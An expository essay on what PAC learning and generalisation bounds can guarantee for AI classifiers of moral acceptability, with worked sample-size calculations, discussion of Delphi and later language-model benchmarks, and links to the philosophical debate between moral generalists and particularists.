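# What PAC learning and generalisation bounds promise for classifiers of moral acceptability

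## What is a classifier of moral acceptability, and what could be guaranteed about it?

A classifier of moral acceptability is a computer program that takes a short description of an action and labels the action "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Its builders collect descriptions that people have already judged and use a learning algorithm to fit a function to those judgements, instead of writing moral rules themselves. Developers use such programs to screen text and to restrain software agents, and some people now turn to language models for moral advice. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of inferring rules from samples, can guarantee that, given enough labelled examples, such a program will probably make few errors on new ones. How useful this guarantee is for moral questions depends on what counts as an error and where the new examples come from.

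### Cases, labels and error

A classifier of moral acceptability receives a description of an action, such as "driving a friend to the airport", and gives a verdict on whether it is acceptable. Each description is a *case*, and its *label* is the verdict that people gave, usually the majority view of several paid annotators. The table shows six invented cases with their labels and the verdicts of an imaginary classifier.

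| Case | Label | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a friend to the airport | acceptable | acceptable |
| Driving a friend to the airport while drunk | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Reading a flatmate's diary | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Shouting in a library | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Shouting in a library because it is on fire | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Handing in a lost wallet | acceptable | acceptable |

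The classifier's output differs from the label in one of the six rows, so its *sample error* on this set is 1/6, or about 17%. In general, the sample error of a classifier h on a set of m labelled cases (x, y) is the fraction of those cases for which h(x) ≠ y.

Developers divide their labelled cases into a *training set*, to which the algorithm fits its function, and a *test set*, which they keep back until the fitting is over. They do this because a low sample error on the training cases proves very little. A program that memorised every training case and returned "acceptable" for everything else would have a training error of zero, but it would label drunk driving acceptable in any case it had not memorised.

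Users care about the classifier's error on cases that nobody has labelled yet. Defining that error requires a *distribution* D, which gives the probabilities of different kinds of cases together with their labels. On a public website, D might give a lot of weight to white lies and late arrivals and almost none to organ trafficking. The *expected error* of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new case drawn from D. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody can write D down. A test set gives a sound estimate if its cases come from *i.i.d. sampling* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each case is a separate draw from the same D. Ten rewordings of one scenario are not independent draws, and cases written by crowdworkers may follow a very different distribution from the questions that reach a hospital chatbot.

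Under this definition, a classifier errs when it disagrees with the label, whether or not the label is right. Expected error weights each case by how often it occurs, so a wrong verdict on the burning library counts as much as a wrong verdict on an equally common case where someone could die.

### Delphi

The fullest published attempt at such a system is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They chose it because many moral verdicts depend on plain facts. For example, judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about live wires. They then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgements that they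 compiled from four existing datasets.

Social Chemistry is by far the largest of the four, with about 1.5 million entries derived from rules of thumb about everyday life. Moral Stories (144,000) pairs moral and immoral actions in short narratives, Social Bias Frames (28,000) covers prejudiced online posts, and ETHICS (21,000) supplies brief, deliberately clear-cut scenarios. The total overstates the number of human judgements, because Jiang and colleagues negated rules to produce opposite statements, combined actions with different contexts, turned statements into questions, and varied the punctuation and word forms. This is sensible engineering, but a rule and its mechanical negation reflect only one human judgement, and the theory's guarantees depend on the number of independent judgements.

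The annotators who supplied the labels were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators, so they took this description from the source datasets' papers. They present the Norm Bank as a record of these participants' views and do not vouch for its correctness. They modelled it on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to gather many people's judgements on particular cases and look for the underlying pattern.

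Delphi produces both a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a phrase such as "it's rude". For some of the scoring, its makers merged positive with discretionary, which leaves the two verdicts of the running example. Delphi's output changes with context. It gives "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child".

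Delphi's main reported result is 92.8% agreement on held-out cases. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 test examples at random and asked three crowdworkers per example whether Delphi's written judgement was plausible, with the majority deciding. The sample error is therefore 7.2%, and with 1,000 independent draws, the underlying rate is within about 1.6 percentage points of that at 95% confidence. The 92.8% figure probably overstates agreement slightly, since it is easier to accept a verdict as plausible than to arrive at the same one unprompted.

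An experiment that varied the amount of training data is more informative about how many examples a learner needs. With 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi already reached 86.9%. The full set raised this to 93.2% on the same measure, so a thousandfold increase in data roughly halved the error. Most of the competence evidently came from what the base model had learned before it saw any Norm Bank labels, and a theory that counts only labelled examples has to account for that earlier learning.

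### Language models since GPT-4

Jiang and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on the Norm Bank. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. They concluded that general training was not enough and that AI systems needed explicit moral instruction. This was a fair description of the models of that time, but it does not fit later models well.

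Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, asked four 2025 models to label short ETHICS cases "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable", using ten prompt styles. With each model's best prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. These scores are not directly comparable with Delphi's, because ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open-weight models on the Norm Bank itself, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used an algorithm to search for the set of labels that was most consistent and mutually predictable under each model, without using any human labels. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, the resulting labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time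 for every model. So models far smaller than the leading ones now exceed GPT-4's earlier score without human labels, though the question format differed somewhat.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 500 items from ETHICS, with three annotators per item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items overall, and on 91% to 94% of those about common-sense morality. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which measure agreement with a majority rather than with another individual. If three people give yes-or-no verdicts and any two agree 88.1% of the time, they split two to one on about 18% of items, and the average annotator sides with the majority on about 94%. That 94% is slightly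 inflated, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. The models are therefore near the level of a typical annotator, perhaps just below it.

The score also depends heavily on the form of the question. When Thomas and colleagues moved from short cases to real disputes from the forum Reddit, with five possible answers about who was at fault, the best accuracy for each model fell to between 59% and 66%. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found a sharper contrast between two of Delphi's own sources. GPT-5 picked the more moral of two actions in Moral Stories 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5 and two open models all scored between 50% and 57% when rating situations from Social Chemistry on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the cases and the permitted answers as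 much as on the classifier, and allowing only two answers removes much of the difficulty.

Researchers disagree about how models reach their verdicts. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking schemes for moral dilemmas and compared them with schemes by professional philosophers. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' considerations, which suggests that the models rarely miss what is relevant. But Zhu and Lazar also review a sceptical finding that irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity, so a system can list the right considerations and still return an unstable verdict.

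Nearly all of this evidence comes from scenarios in which the author has already highlighted the morally relevant features. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models, and almost all used scenarios of this kind. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard. The high scores show that current models handle such scenarios well, but they are weaker evidence of how models would handle a long email thread in which the one troubling sentence is on page four.

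### What the verdicts are for

Filtering is the most modest use. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 100 further examples from a hate-speech dataset, and it beat the best comparison model on two such datasets by about 4% and 6%. They also used it to choose among a story generator's candidate sentences. Human raters found the resulting stories 12% to 31% more considerate towards others than those from the strongest alternatives, and no worse written.

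A classifier can also steer an agent, as in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), where the agents are game-playing programs rewarded in training only for their scores. Separate classifiers use the text of a scene to estimate whether each available action involves seeking power, doing harm or breaching an ethical norm. The system then combines these estimates with the agent's own action probabilities, using adjustable weights, to make objectionable actions less likely, and the agent acts without a person reviewing the estimates.

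Advising people is the riskiest use, and Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi was certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide for everyday ethical decisions. General language models are already used to give advice anyway, such as the healthcare chatbots that Snoswell and colleagues describe, which advise on treatment. *Recognition Without Authorization*, a 2026 study, compared four models with a Reddit forum on relationships. It singled out 153 posts where at least 70% of the relevant comments leaned towards leaving the partner, typically over abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. The models differed from the forum most on these posts. This shows that disagreement with a group's verdicts need not be concentrated in the cases the group finds hard. It doesn't show that the models were wrong, since the forum may be too quick to recommend a break-up.

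### Rossi's question

With such uses in mind, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi asked in *Moral Preferences* (2016) how one could prove that nothing wrong will ever happen. Her examples included self-driving cars, a robot butler that should make dinner but not cook the cat when the fridge is empty, and a healthcare system that should not suggest a therapy only because it is the cheapest. She observed that hand-written rules work only in very narrow domains, that a system that learns from human behaviour may miss basic ethical principles, and that machine learning is opaque and does not ensure correctness.

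A proof could aim at three different guarantees. An *average-case guarantee* bounds the expected error, meaning that the probability of a wrong verdict on a new case from D is at most some small number ε. It allows mistakes and doesn't specify where they fall. It is also much weaker than a guarantee that nothing wrong will ever happen. If the expected error is 0.1% and the system handles 10,000 independent cases, the chance of no errors is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

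A *guarantee for a kind of case* covers every member of a specified set, including rare ones. An example would be "the classifier never labels a description of cooking a pet 'acceptable'". If the set is finite and someone can list it, checking is simple in principle. Jiang and colleagues checked a set like this by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups and running all 8,094 resulting sentences through Delphi, which failed on 1.3% of them. If it had passed them all, the result would have been certain only for those sentences. Adding the word "should" lowered the failure rate to 0.2%, so a reworded sentence has to be checked separately. Covering every wording would require a reliable way to recognise cases of the kind in free text, and that recogniser would itself be a classifier that makes errors.

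A *universal guarantee* would cover every case, and Rossi's question, as worded, is about this kind of guarantee. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) took up her question in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* and argued that no such proof is available, partly because a proof needs a standard of wrongness and ethical theories conflict. Kant's ethics may forbid an act that Mill's utilitarianism requires. A proof is possible only relative to a stated moral framework and in a sufficiently constrained setting. They add that ruling out all wrongdoing in advance would require predicting both the principles a machine will learn and every circumstance in which it will apply them.

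Shaw and colleagues respond by lowering the demand. They argue that society does not require people to be infallible, so it should require machines only to do at least as well as people. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a widely used classifier repeats the same blind spot everywhere it is used, whereas one person's blind spot affects the people around her. With this weaker requirement, Shaw and colleagues can answer yes to a version of Rossi's question. Given enough sample judgements and a suitably restricted set of candidate rules, a machine will with high probability learn to act with only a small error, which is an average-case guarantee. They concede that finding such a set of rules and gathering the samples may be harder than writing the moral decisions down by hand.

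## What does a PAC bound promise, and why does it hold?

Shaw and colleagues based their qualified yes to Rossi's question on a PAC bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the idea comes from "A Theory of the Learnable", a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A PAC bound gives a number of labelled cases that is enough for a learning algorithm to find, with high probability, a classifier with a low expected error. The proof needs only elementary probability, and it shows what we must assume about morality to get the guarantee.

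### The definition

Valiant's paper allowed for learners that receive only part of each case, or that can query cases they choose. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the simpler version that is now standard, in which the learner receives complete cases at random.

The learner chooses from a set of rules H, called the *hypothesis class*. Cases are drawn from an unknown distribution D, and some unknown rule f in H labels every case correctly (the *realizable* setting). The user picks two small numbers, the expected error ε she will tolerate and the probability of failure δ she will accept. An algorithm is a PAC learner for H if, for every choice of ε and δ, it returns a classifier with expected error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when given enough correctly labelled i.i.d. cases from D. The number of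 cases that is enough, m, may depend on ε and δ but not on D or f. The smallest m that works for every D and f is the algorithm's *sample complexity*.

This promise is strong in one respect, because the developer can work out m while knowing nothing about D, and nothing about f except that it belongs to H. But it guarantees only that the learner will probably be approximately right. Servedio explains that a learner can't be exactly right without seeing nearly every possible case, since there may be a rare exception among the cases it hasn't seen. It also can't be certain of being approximately right, since it may draw a very unrepresentative sample.

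δ covers only that second risk, the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose 1,000 teams each collect their own sample from the same D, with m large enough for ε = 5% and δ = 5%. On average, at least 950 of them will end up with a classifier whose expected error is at most 5%. The bound sets no limit on the error of the other 50 or fewer, which could be 6% or 60%. A team can't tell from its training cases which group it is in, because its classifier fits those cases perfectly either way. So δ is a share of possible samples, while ε limits the share of future cases that the lucky teams' classifiers get wrong. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, adds that the guarantee describes the method before anyone has drawn a sample. Strictly speaking, it implies nothing about the particular rule a team ends up with, except that a reliable method produced it.

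### The proof for a finite set of rules

Suppose H contains a finite number of rules, written |H|. The learner collects m labelled cases and returns any rule in H that agrees with all of them. At least one such rule exists, because f is in H.

A rule is *bad* if its expected error is above ε. The learner fails only if it returns a bad rule, which it can do only if that rule has labelled all m cases correctly by luck. A single bad rule labels a random case correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the rule labels all m cases correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.

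H may contain many bad rules, and one survivor is enough to cause trouble. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. There are at most |H| bad rules, so

probability that some bad rule survives ≤ |H| × (1 − ε)^m.

Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the right-hand side is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

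m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many cases, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule the learner might return has an expected error of at most ε. Servedio traces the result to work by Anselm Blumer and others in 1987.

The term ln|H| accounts for choosing a rule after seeing the data. If a developer commits to one rule before testing it, |H| is 1, the term is zero, and 60 cases without a mistake are enough for ε = δ = 5%. A learner that searches through billions of rules is more likely to find an inaccurate one that fits the data by chance, so it needs more cases. The increase is modest because the term grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so squaring the size of H only doubles it.

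### Twenty features

To put numbers into the formula, suppose each description of an action consists of 20 yes/no features, such as whether the action harms anybody, whether the person affected consents and whether it breaks a promise. Suppose also that the correct rule is a *conjunction*, a list of conditions that an acceptable action must meet in full, such as "no broken promise and no deception". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which makes 3^20 rules. One further rule labels everything unacceptable, so |H| = 3^20 + 1, or about 3.5 billion.

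The logarithm of 3.5 billion is about 22, and for δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the formula gives about 25/ε cases. About 500 cases are enough for an expected error of 5%, about 2,500 for 1%, and about 25 million for one in a million. As a check on the figure of 500, the probability that a rule with an error of 5% classifies 500 random cases without a mistake is 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion. Multiplying this by 3.5 billion rules gives 2.5%, which is below the permitted 5%.

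Raising confidence takes far fewer labelled cases than raising accuracy. Keeping ε at 5% and cutting δ from 5% to one in a million takes only about 220 more cases, whereas cutting ε to one in a million takes 25 million. Servedio explains that this holds quite generally, because a developer can run almost any learner several times on fresh samples and then use a few more labelled cases to pick a good result. A published guarantee should therefore be judged by its ε, since a very small δ is not hard to achieve.

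Servedio also gives a simple learner for conjunctions. It starts by requiring all 40 possible conditions, including contradictory pairs such as "harm" and "no harm", so it rejects everything. For each acceptable case it is given, it deletes the conditions that the case fails to meet. For instance, handing in a lost wallet involves no harm and no broken promise, so the learner deletes "harm" and "broken promise". The conditions in the correct rule are never deleted, because every acceptable case meets them, so the learner's only mistakes are to reject acceptable actions.

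That would be an attractive property in a moral classifier, but it depends on the correct rule being a conjunction, and it is easy to find moral verdicts that no conjunction fits. Surgery with the patient's agreement involves harm and consent, a solitary walk involves neither, and both are acceptable. A mugging involves harm without consent and is unacceptable. After seeing the surgery and the walk, the learner has deleted every condition about harm or consent, so it will accept the mugging unless a condition on some other feature excludes it.

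### Why some restriction is unavoidable

This can be fixed by allowing conditions such as "no harm, or consent". Servedio shows that the same learner can handle these if it treats each "or" condition as a new feature, but this makes H larger. The table applies the formula to successively richer classes over the same 20 features, with ε = δ = 5%.

| Rules allowed | Number of rules | Cases that are enough |
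|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 60 |
| Conjunctions of single conditions | 3^20 + 1 | 500 |
| The same, where a condition may join two features with "or" | at most 2^800 | 11,150 |
| The same, where a condition may join three features with "or" | at most 2^9,920 | 137,600 |
| Every function of the 20 features | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million |

The number of examples in the last row is absurdly high, because 20 yes/no features have only 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and someone could label them all by hand with a fourteenth of the effort. Part of the excess comes from the formula, which gives a number that is always enough but often more than necessary. If all combinations were equally common, about 3.1 million random draws would cover 95% of them. A learner that memorised the labels would then be wrong on at most 5% of cases, but no learner could do much better than memorise.

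To see why, suppose a learner has seen half a million labelled combinations and is given a new one. For every function that matches all the labels so far and labels the new case "acceptable", there is another that differs only in labelling that case "unacceptable". The matching functions therefore split evenly between the two verdicts, so the labels seen so far give no reason to prefer either. Averaged over all functions, every learner is wrong on half of the cases it has not seen.

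Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates them with a forecaster who predicts sun or rain for each of three days. Any forecasting method gets every day right in exactly one of the eight possible weather sequences, makes one error in three of them, makes two errors in another three, and gets every day wrong in the last. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the method's average error rate is one half.

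The theorem depends on giving every function equal weight, but nobody believes that moral verdicts are assigned to situations at random. People expect an action to stay wrong if the victim's shirt changes colour. That expectation is itself a restriction on H, and the learner has to get it from somewhere other than the labels. Sterkenburg therefore describes the guarantees of learning theory as relative to a model. Learning theory provides a guarantee for the general recipe "choose the rule in H that fits best" with any suitable H, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular H suits the world.

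### Infinitely many rules

The proof above depends on the number of rules in H, so it fails when H is infinite. Suppose a classifier gives each of the 20 features a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and accepts the action if the total passes a threshold. The weights can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many rules, although many of them agree on every case.

In the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of the richness of H than the number of rules in it. H *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in H produces that labelling. The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Stenseke's example is the class of straight lines that divide a plane into an acceptable and an unacceptable side. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and some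 line produces each of them. Every set of four points has at least one labelling that no line produces, so the VC dimension is 3. For weighted sums of 20 features it is 21, and for the class of all functions of those features it is 1,048,576.

The VC dimension often rises with the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg gives the standard counterexample, a family of sine curves with a single parameter. Its VC dimension is infinite because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. Distribution-free learning is possible, meaning that some sample size gives the PAC guarantee for every D, if and only if H has a finite VC dimension.

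Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, recounts how researchers worked out the number of cases needed in terms of the VC dimension d. An early bound covers every rule in H that fits all m training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, each of them has an expected error of at most

2(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ))/m.

For weighted sums of the 20 features, with ε = δ = 5%, the bound gives about 9,700 cases. In general, the number grows in proportion to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. A 1989 result showed that every learner needs at least a constant multiple of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε cases, so the two differ by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the term in d. For some classes, no learner that always returns a rule from H can remove this factor.

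Steve Hanneke closed the gap in 2016 with a learner that trains many rules on different, carefully overlapping parts of the sample and classifies each new case by majority vote. It achieves the optimal rate, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. With 10,000 cases, it trains about 1,500 rules. Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2023 that *bagging*, an older method that trains each rule on a random resample of the data, is also optimal and needs only about 230. A majority vote among conjunctions is generally not a conjunction, so a developer of a moral classifier who chose conjunctions to get a rule that people could read and dispute may have to give up such a rule to get the best guarantee.

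### When no rule fits the labels

The guarantee so far assumes that some rule in H fits every label, but moral data do not meet this assumption. Annotators disagree, as those of Machidon and colleagues did, and two cases with the same 20 features may get different labels because of something the features leave out. *Agnostic* learning drops the assumption. The learner picks the rule in H with the lowest sample error, and the guarantee becomes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule's expected error is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.

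This takes many more cases. In the realizable setting, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a rule. In the agnostic setting even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates, and random variation in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a finite H, an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding gives the number. The probability that one rule's sample error differs from its expected error by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Summing over all the rules, as before, shows that

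m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ))

is enough to keep every rule's sample error within ε/2 of its expected error. The rule that looks best on the sample is then within ε of the one that is best. For conjunctions of the 20 features and δ = 5%, the two settings compare as follows.

| ε | Some rule in H fits perfectly | No rule need fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 20,500 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 513,000 |
| One in a million | 25 million | 51 trillion |

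Sterkenburg states the general result that the number of examples needed in the worst case has upper and lower bounds both proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so the difference is not an artefact of this particular proof.

The promise is also limited because the best rule in H may be poor. Suppose that 95% of cases are harmless and acceptable, 3% are muggings and 2% are operations to which the patient has agreed, and that no available feature distinguishes the muggings from the operations. The best conjunction is "no harm", which has an error of 2% because it classifies all surgery as unacceptable. More training cases bring the learner's error closer to 2% but never below it. Sterkenburg divides the learner's error into *estimation error*, the gap between its error and that of the best rule in H, and *approximation error*, the error of that best rule. More data reduce the estimation error,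 but only a different H can reduce the approximation error. A richer H usually lowers the approximation error but increases the number of cases needed to control the estimation error.

One way to manage this trade-off is to let H grow with the evidence. *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (Harman and Kulkarni, 2009) describes a method of Vapnik's that arranges rules in a sequence of increasingly rich classes and balances a rule's fit to the data against its position in the sequence. With suitably chosen classes, the method's expected error approaches that of the best possible rule as the data accumulate. But the combined class has an infinite VC dimension, so nobody can calculate beforehand how many cases are needed to bring the error within a given distance of the best. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a developer who has to decide when a system is safe to release.

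### Cases and computing time

All of these bounds are stated in terms of the number of labelled cases and leave out the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. A learner could always try every rule in a finite H, but that may take impractically long. The elimination learner for conjunctions avoids this search because it makes one pass through the cases and checks at most 40 conditions for each.

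Slightly richer rules can be much harder to find. Some rules join two conjunctions with "or". For example, "no harm and no broken promise, or consent and no broken promise" gets surgery, the solitary walk and the mugging right. These rules are few enough that about 940 cases are sufficient for ε = δ = 5%. But according to Stenseke, Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that no efficient algorithm can learn rules of this form if it has to return a rule of the same form. Their proof relies on an unproved assumption close to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check.

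Servedio describes a way around this. Any such rule can be rewritten as a conjunction of two-feature "or" conditions, and the elimination learner finds such conjunctions quickly. But this larger class needs 11,150 cases instead of 940, so the developer must collect about 10,000 more human judgements to make the computation easy. With only 20 features, a computer might manage the harder search anyway, but the difficulty becomes serious as the number of features grows.

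### The bound applied to moral behaviour

Shaw and colleagues applied the finite-class formula to moral action. The learner must find a function from situations to actions. In their epidemic example, a situation consists of facts about the disease, such as how deadly and contagious it is, and the available actions include isolating patients and giving an unsafe vaccine. The best action is the one that leads to the fewest deaths. The learner learns a score for each action in each situation and takes the highest-scoring action.

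Shaw and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to explain that the guarantee depends on H. In an illustration, they generate a map of correct actions by dividing the space of situations into regions around a few central points, then train two algorithms on the same samples. Both fit the samples perfectly, but the one that assumes such regions recovers the map much more faithfully than the other, a general-purpose neural network. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may succeed elsewhere because they implicitly favour the kinds of function that occur in nature, but consider this preference far too vague to support a guarantee about moral action. So their yes to Rossi holds only if the correct moral strategy belongs to a known and manageable family of functions.

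Shaw and colleagues call the formula a lower bound on the number of samples required, but it gives a number that is always sufficient. Someone who read 14.5 million as a minimum would conclude that moral learning was hopeless with less, though far fewer cases might be enough, as Shaw and colleagues themselves remark. They also note that a model with d adjustable parameters, each with k possible settings, has k^d rules, so the number given by the formula grows in proportion to d. By this count, a network with a billion two-valued parameters would need nearly 14 billion cases for an error of 5%, which makes it doubtful that such bounds are useful for large neural networks.

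The other correction concerns Shaw and colleagues' assumption that the training situations are drawn uniformly from the space of all situations. The theorem holds for any D, so it doesn't need this assumption, which can make the guarantee worthless for moral cases. Suppose that an acceptable action must meet ten conditions, each about a different one of the 20 features. If every combination of features is equally likely, only one case in 1,024 is acceptable, and a classifier that rejects everything has an expected error of about 0.1%. With 500 training cases, there is a 61% chance that none is acceptable, in which case the elimination learner produces exactly that classifier. It satisfies the bound but is useless, because the situations people actually ask about are mostly ordinary ones in which many actions are acceptable.

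Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, approaches the same mathematics from virtue ethics, which holds that people become good through practice and experience. He asks how many labelled examples of courageous acts a machine would need to recognise courage in new ones. He states the PAC bound and Hanneke's rate and accepts both (though in one sentence he calls δ the generalisation error, which is ε). He objects that learning works only if the developer builds in assumptions, and that in ethics those assumptions need a moral justification that learning theory cannot supply. He quotes Karl Popper's remark that the architects of a learning machine "must decide a priori what constitutes its 'world'".

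Whoever chooses the 20 features decides that two actions with the same 20 values must receive the same verdict. If no feature records whether the person affected is a child, the classifier treats that fact as morally irrelevant unless another feature happens to reflect it. No amount of data will correct this, because the data describe each action only by those 20 features.

Stenseke goes further and doubts that a learning system can produce any new moral insight, since its makers must already have the answers they want it to find. That seems too strong, because a learner that starts with 500 verdicts and the assumption that the rule is a conjunction can then judge a million combinations. Nobody has considered nearly all of these, and some of the learner's verdicts may surprise its makers. Sterkenburg's general reply to scepticism about induction is also relevant, namely that all inquiry begins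 from beliefs the inquirer doesn't currently doubt, and learning theory is about how to proceed from them. But moral assumptions are harder to test than most. A forecaster can check a model against the weather, whereas the developer of a moral classifier can check it only against more human verdicts, and the people who give them may share the assumption that needs testing.

### Does learning presuppose moral principles?

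Restricting H seems to take a side in the old dispute between moral generalists and particularists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes generalists as holding that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists as denying this. The particularists' best-known argument is *holism about reasons*, the claim that a consideration that favours an action in one context may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive.

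Neither a conjunction of single conditions nor a weighted sum can represent this, because in both of them a feature works in the same direction everywhere. If morality is holistic in this way, both classes contain at best a rough approximation to it. But holism alone doesn't require H to include every function. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists whose arguments the encyclopedia reviews, point out that context may alter reasons in regular ways, and that principles can include the exceptions. In "no harm, or consent", for example, consent removes the usual objection to harm. In the table of rule classes, letting the relevance of one feature depend on another raises the number of sufficient cases from 500 to 11,150, and bringing in a third feature raises it to about 138,000.

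The difficulty arises with the more radical view that no finite set of principles captures how reasons interact. McKeever and Ridge argue that a person could not become reliably good at judging new situations unless morality were sufficiently patterned, with a limited number of considerations and a limited number of factors that modify them. Their argument closely resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, which supports the argument's central step. If any pattern of verdicts were as likely as any other, experience of some cases would not help with the rest. One of the replies the encyclopedia reports is that moral skill may be wide-ranging and still fail in completely new circumstances.

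Learning theory gives some support to that reply too. An agnostic bound requires only a restricted H, and it is useful if some rule in H correctly classifies most of the cases that are common under D. That rule needn't be true or explain why actions are right or wrong. A particularist can accept that everyday verdicts about lost wallets and broken promises are regular enough for such a rule to exist, while denying that a principle underlies them. She has reason to doubt that the regularity extends to unusual cases, and the bound gives her no reason to stop doubting it, because cases with little weight under D contribute little to the expected error.

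In *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005), the philosopher Gilbert Harman used learning theory to defend the particularist claim that someone can reasonably accept a judgement about a specific case without first accepting, even tacitly, an exceptionless general principle. His argument relies on *transduction*, a method in statistical learning theory that draws conclusions about new cases directly. Transduction can be more effective than first generalising and then applying the generalisation, so it can be reasonable to use, in ethics as elsewhere.

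Suppose a hospital ethics committee has 200 past decisions and ten new requests. The inductive approach is to find a rule that fits the 200 decisions and apply it to the ten requests. Transduction also uses the knowledge of which ten cases have come up. The committee doesn't have to choose between rules that agree on all 210 cases and differ only on others it may never see. It only has to choose among the 2^10 = 1,024 ways of deciding the ten requests, which is easier than settling every case that could arise.

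The argument shows that a particular judgement can be reasonable without a prior principle. The committee still needs assumptions, because the 200 decisions can't favour one of the 1,024 outcomes over another unless something links old cases to new ones, such as a view about which cases are alike. The argument also may not cover neural networks, which some have suggested reason from case to case without rules. Harman and Kulkarni (2009) reply in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* that a network with fixed weights defines a function from features to verdicts, and that this function is a rule. By this standard, a classifier like Delphi generalises first and then applies the result, although its rule is far too complicated for anyone to state as a principle. Harman considers it a difficult empirical question whether people ever reach moral judgements by transduction.

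## Do the bounds cover the large neural networks that make these judgements?

The finite-class formula applies to neural networks because each setting of the weights is one rule, and the number of settings is finite when a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Delphi has 11 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they occupy 176 billion bits, so |H| is 2 to the power of 176 billion and ln|H| is about 1.2 × 10^11. For an expected error of 7%, roughly what Delphi achieved, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion labelled cases, a million times the 1.7 million that Delphi's makers had.

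This calculation assumes that some network fits every label. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected error at no more than √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/2m) above the training error. With 1.7 million cases, that margin is about 19,000 percentage points. Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because it is true but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

Delphi reached 13.1% error with fewer than 2,000 examples. For the same error, the formula gives about 930 billion cases, roughly half a billion times as many. That many cases are sufficient but not necessary, yet a bound this much too high must leave out most of what made the learning possible.

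### What a count of rules leaves out

The count of rules leaves out the effect of pretraining, since the count is the same whether training starts from UNICORN, Delphi's base model, or from random weights. It also doesn't reflect that training tends to find some networks more readily than others, even when all of them fit the labels equally well.

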